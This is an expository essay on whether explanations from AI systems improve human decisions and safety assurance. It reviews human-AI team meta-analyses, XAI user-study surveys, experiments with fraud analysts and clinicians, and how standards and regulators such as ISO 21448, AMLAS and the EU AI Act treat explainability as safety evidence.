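*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers, to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. People with AI did much better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

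When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on human oversight, since organisations often bring in an AI because it is better than their staff.

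They concluded that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into other questions, such as how to divide the work. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the same 74 papers and objected that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and never told people whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

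The re-analysis again compared the combination with the better of the person and the AI:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

(The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.)

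When people had explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that the true difference is positive. Without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations direct people's attention to particular features, and feedback lets them learn whether those features are reliable. In the hospital, a doctor who found out each time whether the lung had collapsed might notice that the network was often wrong when its heatmap marked a drain.

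The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses 24 of the 172 results with explanations, and its interval includes zero. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the re-analysis, lists the ten papers with feedback, only four of which tested explanations. One of the four used the same three tasks as Bansal's experiment, where people got feedback but explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. That experiment also used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to outperform either alone.

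Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such differences between studies by adding one characteristic at a time to the analysis, using those that Vaccaro's team had recorded. The association with feedback kept the same direction in all 12 versions. But none of the 74 papers included an experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed before anyone can call feedback the cause.

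If this is right, explanations will be most useful where people soon learn the correct answer. In those settings, an organisation can also count the AI's errors directly.

### Accuracy is not reliance

All these analyses pool task performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well merely by complying. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, for instance, the whole gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without.

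Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of reliance behaviour, with separate results for right and wrong advice. The nearest is a meta-analysis of trust, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. That correlation can't show whether people came to trust systems that deserved it or just accepted more errors.

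Older research on automation examines a similar question about transparency, meaning displays that show operators what an automated system is doing and why. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

### The effect a safety argument needs

A safety argument that relies on a human check needs to know how many of the AI's dangerous errors get past the person. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that number, particularly when errors are rare. Imagine an AI that gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 20 of them. Here are three invented sets of results, again with a standard deviation of 10 points:

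| | No explanations | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 980) | 882 | 882 | 902 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Right decisions (out of 1,000) | 890 | 894 | 906 |
| SMD for accuracy | – | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Errors that get past the person | 12 | 8 | 16 |

Explanation A prevents a third of the errors that used to get through, but its SMD of 0.04 looks negligible. Explanation B lets a third more errors through, yet its SMD is 0.16, at the top of Haag's interval, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would rank it above A. A is the safer choice if accepting wrong advice can kill someone while rejecting right advice only wastes a few minutes.

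Whether explanations are useful for safety depends on how much they increase the share of dangerous errors that people catch, and on how large an increase the safety target requires. A pooled SMD of 0.09 doesn't show this, and a larger one wouldn't either. If the system in this example makes 20 dangerous errors per 1,000 cases and the target allows at most ten to get through, people must catch at least half. An explanation that raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% could move the system from missing the target to meeting it. Raising the rate from 60% to 70% adds some margin, while raising it from 10% to 30% still leaves the system short of the target.

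The safety case would also need the lower end of the estimate to meet the target, since the average could easily be too optimistic. The estimate would need to come from normal work, but Berger and colleagues report in a preprint that all 370 results in Vaccaro's collection came from laboratory or online settings, with people doing one task at a time.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy omits much of what matters in high-stakes work. They suggest weighting each kind of error by its severity and note that including a person may be worthwhile, even when the AI is more accurate, if the person prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. Meta-analysts could test whether explanations help people prevent such mistakes if researchers published results for each case and marked whether the AI's advice was right or wrong.

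## What surveys of research and practice found

Haag could pool only 33 studies from a literature of more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI. Other researchers have tried to count how many papers in that literature tested explanations on people, and a few have studied the people who use these methods at work.

### Counting the tests

The lowest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. A second search kept only the 253 that also used terms for testing with humans or users. Three people scored each of these and found 128 in which researchers had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254. Of the others, 109 included no such test and 16 were off topic. Suh had expected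 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The second search looked for "human" or "user" just before words like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not look for "user study", the usual name for this kind of research, or for "participants", so a paper whose abstract described a user study with 60 participants could have counted as untested. A tenfold error is quite possible, though Suh and colleagues reply that even this would only raise the share to 7%. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh's team found.

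Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. 56% tested faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches the model's behavior, while 11% included a user study. The papers therefore evaluated explanations against the model more often than they tested whether the explanations helped people.

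The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Because the sample was so small, the real error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Wrong "yes" answers distort a figure most when "yes" is rare. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 5% of the papers without a user study, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the reported 11%. The 77% figure is more reliable, but nobody counted new methods in other areas of machine learning for comparison, so a share that high may be normal for these conferences.

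| Count | Papers included | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search across all fields | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Papers from one computer vision and one language conference | 19% and 20% |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 papers with user studies | All, by selection |

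The percentages differ partly because the surveys used different search terms and partly because they divided by different sets of papers. The 18,254 papers include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a specialist can check the discovery itself and a user study may be unnecessary. The conference papers are a narrower group but exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An older survey of 300 papers from top AI conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five tested explanations on people. "Fewer than 1%" is therefore a poor figure to cite, but in all the general counts, most papers on explanations do not test them on people.

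### The quality of the user studies

Many of the tests researchers did run were weak. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they surveyed lacked placebo explanations, a baseline comparison, a discussion of limitations or enough detail for others to repeat the work. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information. If people do equally well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation is not helping them. The participants and tasks in most studies also bore little resemblance to real users and real work, which the DARPA psychologists had complained about too.

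Of Suh's 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked people little more than whether they thought a method was explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to an obviously worse one. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found similar gaps, including unspecified measures and missing information on participants' familiarity with AI.

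### What users of the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Twenty-six of them (76%) said the methods had helped at least moderately. Fifteen (44%) said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. At least seven people must therefore have found the methods helpful despite this difficulty.

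Both answers can be reasonable. About half of the respondents wanted to debug or improve a model, and even a partly wrong explanation can lead them to a useful test, as with the wolves and the snow. But 59% wanted to enhance trust. A wrong explanation is more dangerous for that purpose, because people may accept it without running a test that would expose it.

Eight respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of them expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs. This is a poor way to find faults, since the most useful explanation is often one nobody expected. When choosing a method, 53% relied on ease of use or good documentation and 47% on popularity, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method.

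The survey had only 34 respondents, of whom 71% worked in universities and only six in industry. People who like explanations may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence about how researchers use these methods than about how companies do. Only three respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal.

### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues asked more directly about safety. In early 2024 they interviewed 15 people who knew both explainable AI and certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets a standard. The interviewees all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own contacts.

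Several interviewees had used explanations successfully. One found errors in an image application, another found bias in a text application, and a third discovered groups in the data that specialists considered sensible. Others described failures, such as explanations that were too complicated for their users and methods that missed frequency patterns in sensor-like data recorded over time. Many used SHAP because it was free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms of it.

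They saw much less value in explanations as an assurance that a system is safe. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. Two raised a problem specific to certification. Certifiers normally assume that a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check whether it meets the standard, but a saliency map can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest. So either the manufacturer must guarantee that the map is right, which current methods hardly allow, or the certifier must learn enough about explanation methods to judge how the manufacturer made the map.

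Ten of the 15 interviewees still called explanations a helpful asset in certification, and two more agreed on certain conditions, such as clear guidelines or access to the model and data. Some argued that explanations should be one piece of evidence because certification is supposed to prevent dangerous defects, and explanations had helped them find defects early. They also wanted testing and formal verification, with a human inspector weighing all the evidence. But only one of the 15 expected explanations to have more than a medium impact.

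This position is sensible if the evidence records which explanations the engineers examined, what faults they suspected, which tests they ran and what they fixed. An inspector can check such a record, and it shows that the developer looked for faults, but it does not show how often the finished system fails.

One interviewee pointed out that testing has difficulties too. Software testers usually assume that one test case can represent a group of similar cases, and that a competent programmer will not produce errors that look random. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, so certifiers who distrust explanations still have to work out which tests would be enough.

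### Fraud analysts and their placebos

Experiments with professionals doing their own jobs are rare. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one with three fraud analysts who review payments for a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives every payment a risk score. Software approves the safest payments and rejects the riskiest, and analysts decide the ones in between.

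*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the uncertain payments in reality, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also measured lost revenue, including long-term effects. By their estimates, approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80.

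The analysts judged 500 past payments under each of seven conditions:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter (another feature attribution method) | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
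| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| The same, with random features as the explanation | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant features as the explanation | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

The last two rows are placebos. The irrelevant features included the last two digits of an internet address. Real explanations did no better than these placebos or the risk score alone, and the differences in lost revenue could all be due to chance. Explanations slowed the analysts down and made them more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

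With any of the three real explanations, the analysts caught about ten percentage points less of the fraud than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this gap could also be due to chance. But missed fraud is the expensive error here, and the experiment was too small to rule out that the explanations made analysts miss more of it.

It also had only three analysts, who became more practised as they moved through the conditions in nearly the same order: payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say which change made the earlier benefit disappear. The two experiments still show that a favourable result can depend on details, such as how common fraud is, that a published summary may omit. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said explanations had helped them decide where to look,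 but they also wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features fitted the company's past decisions.

### Matching documents

Chen and Talwalkar worked on the fraud experiment, and their *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) discusses it alongside a second experiment, about matching scientific papers to peer reviewers. The second experiment, reported in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used a substitute task with 271 people recruited online instead of real editors. Participants read a short summary and picked the news article it described from three candidates. A model gave each article a similarity score.

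On the hard questions, all three articles covered similar events, and the article with the highest score was right only a third of the time, no better than guessing. People who saw only the scores got 46.6% right, while those who also saw SHAP highlights, which mark the words that raised or lowered the score, got 35.2%. People who saw highlights on the sentences in each article that were most similar to those in the summary got 58.6% right and worked faster.

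SHAP explained the score, as it was designed to, but the score was of little use on these questions, where people needed to find the detail that set one article apart. In one example about a volcano, that detail was a rise in river levels, which SHAP did not visibly highlight. The sentence highlights made it easier to check each article against the summary, which fits the results of the maze experiments. Most people in every group said their highlights were helpful, including those who did worse with them.

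The result is good evidence that aids should be designed around a task, but it is weaker evidence about peer review, where an editor knows the field and reads long papers.

### A hospital system without explanations

Doctors at Duke University's hospital adopted a system whose developers had not tried to explain its output. Sepsis Watch looks for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) describe how they built and introduced it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. A neural network estimates each adult patient's risk every hour. A nurse watches the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about patients at high risk, and the doctor decides whether to treat them. Only about one in five high-risk alerts was correct, so the doctor's judgement mattered a great deal.

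The team gave explanations a low priority because experts disagree about what sepsis is and often about who has it, and because treatment rules are the same whatever the cause. They concentrated on other ways of earning trust. They tested the model on the hospital's own patients, including patients from a later period than the training data. Before launch, a few clinical experts used the system for three months during a silent trial. The team also registered a clinical trial with its outcomes fixed in advance, discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets, and set up an outside board to oversee safety.

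They also gave staff a one-page fact sheet about the model. It stated that the model could not give reasons for a high score, and it listed the test results and the intended use. It warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and instructed staff to stop using it if its performance deteriorated. This is close to safety assurance because it specifies an operating domain and a condition for withdrawing the system.

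The nurses at Duke still needed reasons for their phone calls. Without being told to, they began reading a patient's full record before calling, so that they could justify the call with facts about the patient and answer the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a clinical decision needs a justification but that a model's output need not be explainable.

This is the developers' own account of one hospital, written before they had results from the trial. It shows that professionals will work with an opaque model when they have other reasons to trust it, but it cannot show that patients did better or that a version with explanations would have worked less well.

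### Why so many methods and so few tests

Several of these researchers suspect that their field rewards the wrong work. Moshkovitz and colleagues want conference reviewers to treat problem definition and evaluation as serious contributions, and Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to value good user studies more. Suh and colleagues ask reviewers to push back when a paper claims explainability without evidence. These proposals suggest that a new method is quick to publish, while a proper test takes longer, requires psychologists or other specialists, and earns less credit.

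Parts of this account have good support. User studies are expensive. Chen and Talwalkar's work with fraud analysts took the analysts away from their normal jobs, and the two researchers now suggest first screening explanations with simulated users, which are models trained to make the same decision from the same information. Evaluation also draws on other disciplines, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites earlier work that found machine learning and human-computer interaction developing explainability separately. New methods also brought attention. Jessica Hullman credits the field with hundreds of papers, many of them highly cited, and dozens of workshops, even though it never settled what an explanation is supposed to do.

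The claim about motives is still conjecture. None of these surveys compared conference acceptance rates for new methods and evaluations, or asked researchers why they had skipped a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues call their own remark about cost and speed anecdotal. Some researchers may have thought a test was unnecessary. Suh and colleagues found papers whose authors claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiments, and others that treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in plain language. The problem may also exist outside explainable AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that when Suh's team presented their results, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security said their own fields had the same gap.

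Rewarding researchers for user studies would produce better evidence about whether explanations help people, but the certification experts mainly valued explanations for finding faults. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare how many faults engineers found with and without explanations, and measure how much the repairs reduced the system's errors. The closest figure in these surveys comes from a language model that recorded only what the conference papers claimed. It classified 76% of them as claiming some concrete benefit, a category that includes debugging, better performance and the discovery of spurious correlations.

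## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

Standards and laws set out what evidence a manufacturer has to produce to show that its product is safe. They therefore also show how much weight the people who approve products give to explanations.

Many of these documents distinguish verification from validation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) takes its definitions from an international forum of medical device regulators. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. For example, brakes that stop a car within the specified 40 metres pass verification, but they fail validation if the car's intended use requires it to stop within 30.

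### Why learned components strain older standards

The main older standards are IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. They suit software that people write line by line. Suppose a train's doors must stay shut above 5 km/h. A programmer writes a line that compares the speed with 5, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to that line. A tester can try 4, 5 and 6 km/h, and because the code treats all speeds above 5 alike, the result at 6 also holds for 60.

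This approach fails for a network that detects pedestrians. Nobody can fully describe which pixels make up a pedestrian, so training examples replace much of the specification. If the network misses a man in a red coat, there is no faulty line of code to find and correct. Detecting him in one picture is also weak evidence that the network will detect him in the next, because nobody knows which pictures it treats alike.

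In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) also point out that engineers can't work out in detail what retraining has changed, so they have to validate the whole system again each time.

Morikawa and Matsubara also rated how well four XAI techniques could help specify requirements, keep the implementation consistent with them, test the software's internals and manage the quality of development. None fully supported any of these activities. They thought LIME could partly support internal tests, while CORELS, which learns a readable list of rules, could partly support everything except quality management. These ratings were their own judgement, not experimental results.

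Another of their solutions, adding a runtime monitor, is much more conventional. If the monitor is independent enough of the learned component, engineers can treat that component as unrelated to safety and apply the strict requirements to the monitor instead. This works well when a dangerous output is easy to recognise, such as a steering angle too sharp for the car's speed. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch, because the monitor needs another way to detect the person.

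Regulators were slow to address the certification of machine learning. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that nobody had yet released a standard specifically for it. XAI therefore had no such standard to be part of during most of the years when researchers were promoting it.

### Numerical targets for road vehicles

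ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in fog. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard requires numerical acceptance criteria for each safety goal and validation targets that help show the system meets them.

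ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are broader. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements, data, testing, operation and safety arguments for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark. A manufacturer can include explanations in its safety argument under either document.

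The University of York's AMLAS method gives developers more detailed instructions for building a safety case for a learned component. It is guidance, not law. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. They begin with what the whole car has to do and derive three requirements for the detector:

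- It must detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of it reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developers then translate the three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure that combines finding, classifying and locating objects. The detector must reach that score across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. A combined score could hide a dangerous number of missed signs if the detector raises few false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three requirements.

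The method also covers the data and the finished car. In the example, the pictures came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that Britain does not use. They had too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added artificial ones. They must not use a separate team's test data during development, and they repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse.

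AMLAS requires at least evidence of performance and robustness. It lists interpretability with reusability and other practical qualities that developers may also want, and developers must show that pursuing these does not compromise safety. AMLAS also allows for cases where interpretability matters to safety. A note in the guidance, quoted on 8fold Governance's *What is AMLAS?* page, suggests that experts may then need to evaluate the explanations inside the application.

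### Four categories of safety evidence

Burton explains how evidence of different kinds can support one numerical target. He starts with a contract between the learned component and the rest of the system:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i, A is the set of assumptions about operating conditions, and G is what the system guarantees under those conditions. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that it is daylight and the person is within 50 metres, and G might be that the detector finds the person within three frames.

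Nobody can check this for every street scene, so the acceptance criterion is a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

Burton warns that any estimate of the success rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs, which engineers can never know exactly. Suppose AC, the lowest acceptable success rate, is 99.9%, and a detector finds 99.99% of pedestrians in plain view and 99% of those who are partly hidden. If 5% of pedestrians are partly hidden, the overall rate is 99.94% and the detector passes. If 10% are partly hidden, the overall rate is 99.89% and the same detector fails.

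Because a test result on its own leaves this kind of doubt, Burton combines four categories of evidence:

- **Direct measurement:** engineers test the system on representative inputs and count the failures.
- **Analysis of weaknesses:** they study where errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how small changes to an input affect the output.
- **Measures during operation:** they show how many of the remaining errors other safeguards catch, such as a comparison with radar.
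- **Measures during design:** they justify the training data and the type of model, and improve them or narrow the operating domain if the other evidence is too weak.

Explanations are used mainly to analyze weaknesses. Burton suggests using heatmaps to look for why a network fails on particular inputs, but he notes that such methods may not directly measure anything that leads to errors. These methods can complement other analyses or increase confidence in them. Burton also lists a lack of explainability as a factor that can make safety measures less effective, because engineers who can't tell why a network fails will find it harder to prevent or catch the failure.

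This role is consistent with the track record of explanations as a debugging aid. But Burton's scheme is a proposal, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet settled which methods and measurements would make such an argument convincing.

### Aviation, medicine and European law

Aviation guidance defines the role of explainability more clearly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes explanations for users, such as pilots, from explanations for the engineers who develop a system and the people who investigate it afterwards. It also sets objectives for data, training and testing, which it calls learning assurance. The agency therefore expects explanations as part of the evidence, to a degree that depends on the application. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

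The US Federal Aviation Administration has explored a more general alternative to DO-178C. As Tambon and colleagues describe it, a developer would have to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. The last condition is especially hard for learned components to meet, because they can acquire behaviour nobody requested, such as the X-ray networks' reliance on chest drains. Explanations might help engineers discover such behaviour, but the approach has no checklist of acceptable evidence and had not been widely adopted by 2021. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety describes how it plans to develop assurance methods but does not set certification criteria.

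In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for transparency in 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. If the logic isn't available, a manufacturer can follow the principles by describing how well the model works without explaining it. The FDA's clearances for collapsed-lung software are consistent with this. Their public summaries report test results and contain no heatmaps.

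Explanations can matter more in deciding whether American medical device law applies. Since 2016, that law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. It is based on the assumption that doctors who can check the reasons will not rely mainly on the software, which the experiments on overreliance suggest is optimistic.

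The EU's AI Act comes closest to making interpretability a legal duty. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

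The Act does not require providers to use SHAP, heatmaps or any other XAI method. Clear instructions and well-calibrated confidence scores might be enough for some systems. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) cites interpretability criteria as an example of where more detailed guidance is needed, perhaps for each area of risk. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

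Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Lawyers had disputed whether the GDPR gave people such a right. An explanation helps someone contest a decision about themselves, even if it contributes nothing to a safety case.

| Document | Status | Main evidence or duty | Place of explanations |
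|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full standard | Numerical acceptance criteria and validation targets | Possible support for engineers' analysis |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Specification and standard | A safety argument backed by evidence | Possible support chosen by the developer |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Performance, robustness, data and deployment checks | Only if the application needs them |
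| European aviation guidance | Non-binding, with formal specifications proposed | Learning assurance and risk assessment | Expected where relevant, for users, engineers and investigators |
| FDA transparency principles | Non-binding | Information about purpose, development and performance | Advised for users when the logic is available |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a delay to high-risk duties proposed in 2025 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and oversight | Interpretable output required, but no particular XAI method |

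### Making interpretability a requirement

If a system needs to be interpretable, someone has to decide how interpretable is enough. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offered a reusable structure for arguing that a system meets that standard. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram where a main claim branches into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), the main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context. Developers must first ask why their project needs interpretability.

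Ward's *Interpretability requirements* divides that question into what needs explaining, when and to whom. An engineer checking a model before release usually needs to understand its general behaviour. A doctor needs to understand its output for a particular patient, and an accident investigator needs to understand the decision that went wrong.

In the hospital, the developers might claim that doctors can recognise when the network has based a diagnosis on a chest drain. They could support this with a test in which doctors review results from a faulty network. If the doctors catch only a third of the errors, the claim fails, even if they like the heatmaps. *Ethical Assurance* quotes a similar argument that "soft constraints" such as interpretability may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but that anyone who makes them safety requirements must link them clearly to safety outcomes.

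The same structure can support claims that have little to do with safety. The Alan Turing Institute offers one argument pattern for explainability and another for fairness in digital mental health tools. A patient may deserve to understand why an app recommended a treatment even if the explanation does not make the recommendation safer.

### Explanations in a ventilator safety case

Jia and colleagues worked through a fuller example, a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. Leaving it in too long causes discomfort and raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

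Jia and colleagues first considered interpretable models. On the same data, a convolutional neural network had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.81 for a decision tree. They agree with Rudin that developers should choose an interpretable model when it performs about as well, but here the network performed considerably better. So they chose the network and used post-hoc explanations in three parts of the safety argument.

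The team began with the training data. Some patients had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal, and the team suspected that these cases might teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one version of the network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The version trained with the failed removals wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed.

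The team used influence functions, which estimate how giving a training case slightly more weight would change the error on a test case. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed removals, so the team left such patients out of the training data. The method gave them a plausible reason to do so, but they applied it to only one test patient. Comparing how often each version of the model recommended removal too early across all the test patients would be better evidence. Those patients should include people whose removals failed, because a hospital can't identify all of them in advance.

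Next, the team averaged feature attributions over the whole dataset to check whether the network used medically sensible information. The most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. This fitted clinical evidence, including a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as the team expected.

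The check was worthwhile because doctors could have spotted an absurd feature at the top of the list. But a near-zero average for ethnicity does not show that it never changes a prediction. A hospital worried about unequal treatment would still need to count errors separately for each group.

Finally, they used counterfactuals to examine robustness. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 meant that she should stay on the ventilator. A program found three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. Each changed at least five of the 25 features, which the team took as a sign of robustness for this patient, though they acknowledged that one patient was not enough.

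The program found some changes that reverse the prediction, but it might have missed a smaller change that does the same. A counterfactual therefore shows only that the safe distance is no larger than the change it found. A safety claim needs a guarantee that no change below a certain size can reverse the prediction, which formal verification can sometimes provide. All three altered records also included a successful breathing trial, which would be a good reason for a doctor to change the decision too.

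The team combined this evidence with the network's test performance in a partial safety argument. They left the branches on data quality and technical validation undeveloped, and they saw no role for XAI in technical validation, which checks that the software works correctly and gives repeatable results. They said the evidence was not enough to justify using the network on patients and that such systems often need clinical trials.

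The main claim was also vague, requiring only that the prediction of readiness be "timely", whereas the stop-sign example specified 95% of frames within 80 metres. Without a limit on how often the network may recommend removal too early, nobody can say whether an AUC of 0.92 is good enough. Explanations can't supply that limit, so doctors and safety engineers have to set it by considering the harm from early and late removal.

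### Proposals for a larger role

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, call explainability the foundation of every part of responsible AI, including safety, and cite work in which it helped people assess fairness and robustness. That work supports using explainability as a tool, but calling it the foundation goes too far, because engineers can measure a detector's performance in fog without explaining its decisions.

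*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) makes a stronger argument for explanations in end-to-end systems, where a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. These systems have no separate pedestrian detector for engineers to test, so engineers lose a convenient way of finding out what went wrong. Explanations might recover some of that information.

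Britain's medicines regulator convened a group of health professionals, regulators and data scientists to consider explanations in medical devices. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) reports that explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in a pilot study, but that overreliance raised safety concerns. The paper still concludes that explainable AI is crucial for ensuring safety.

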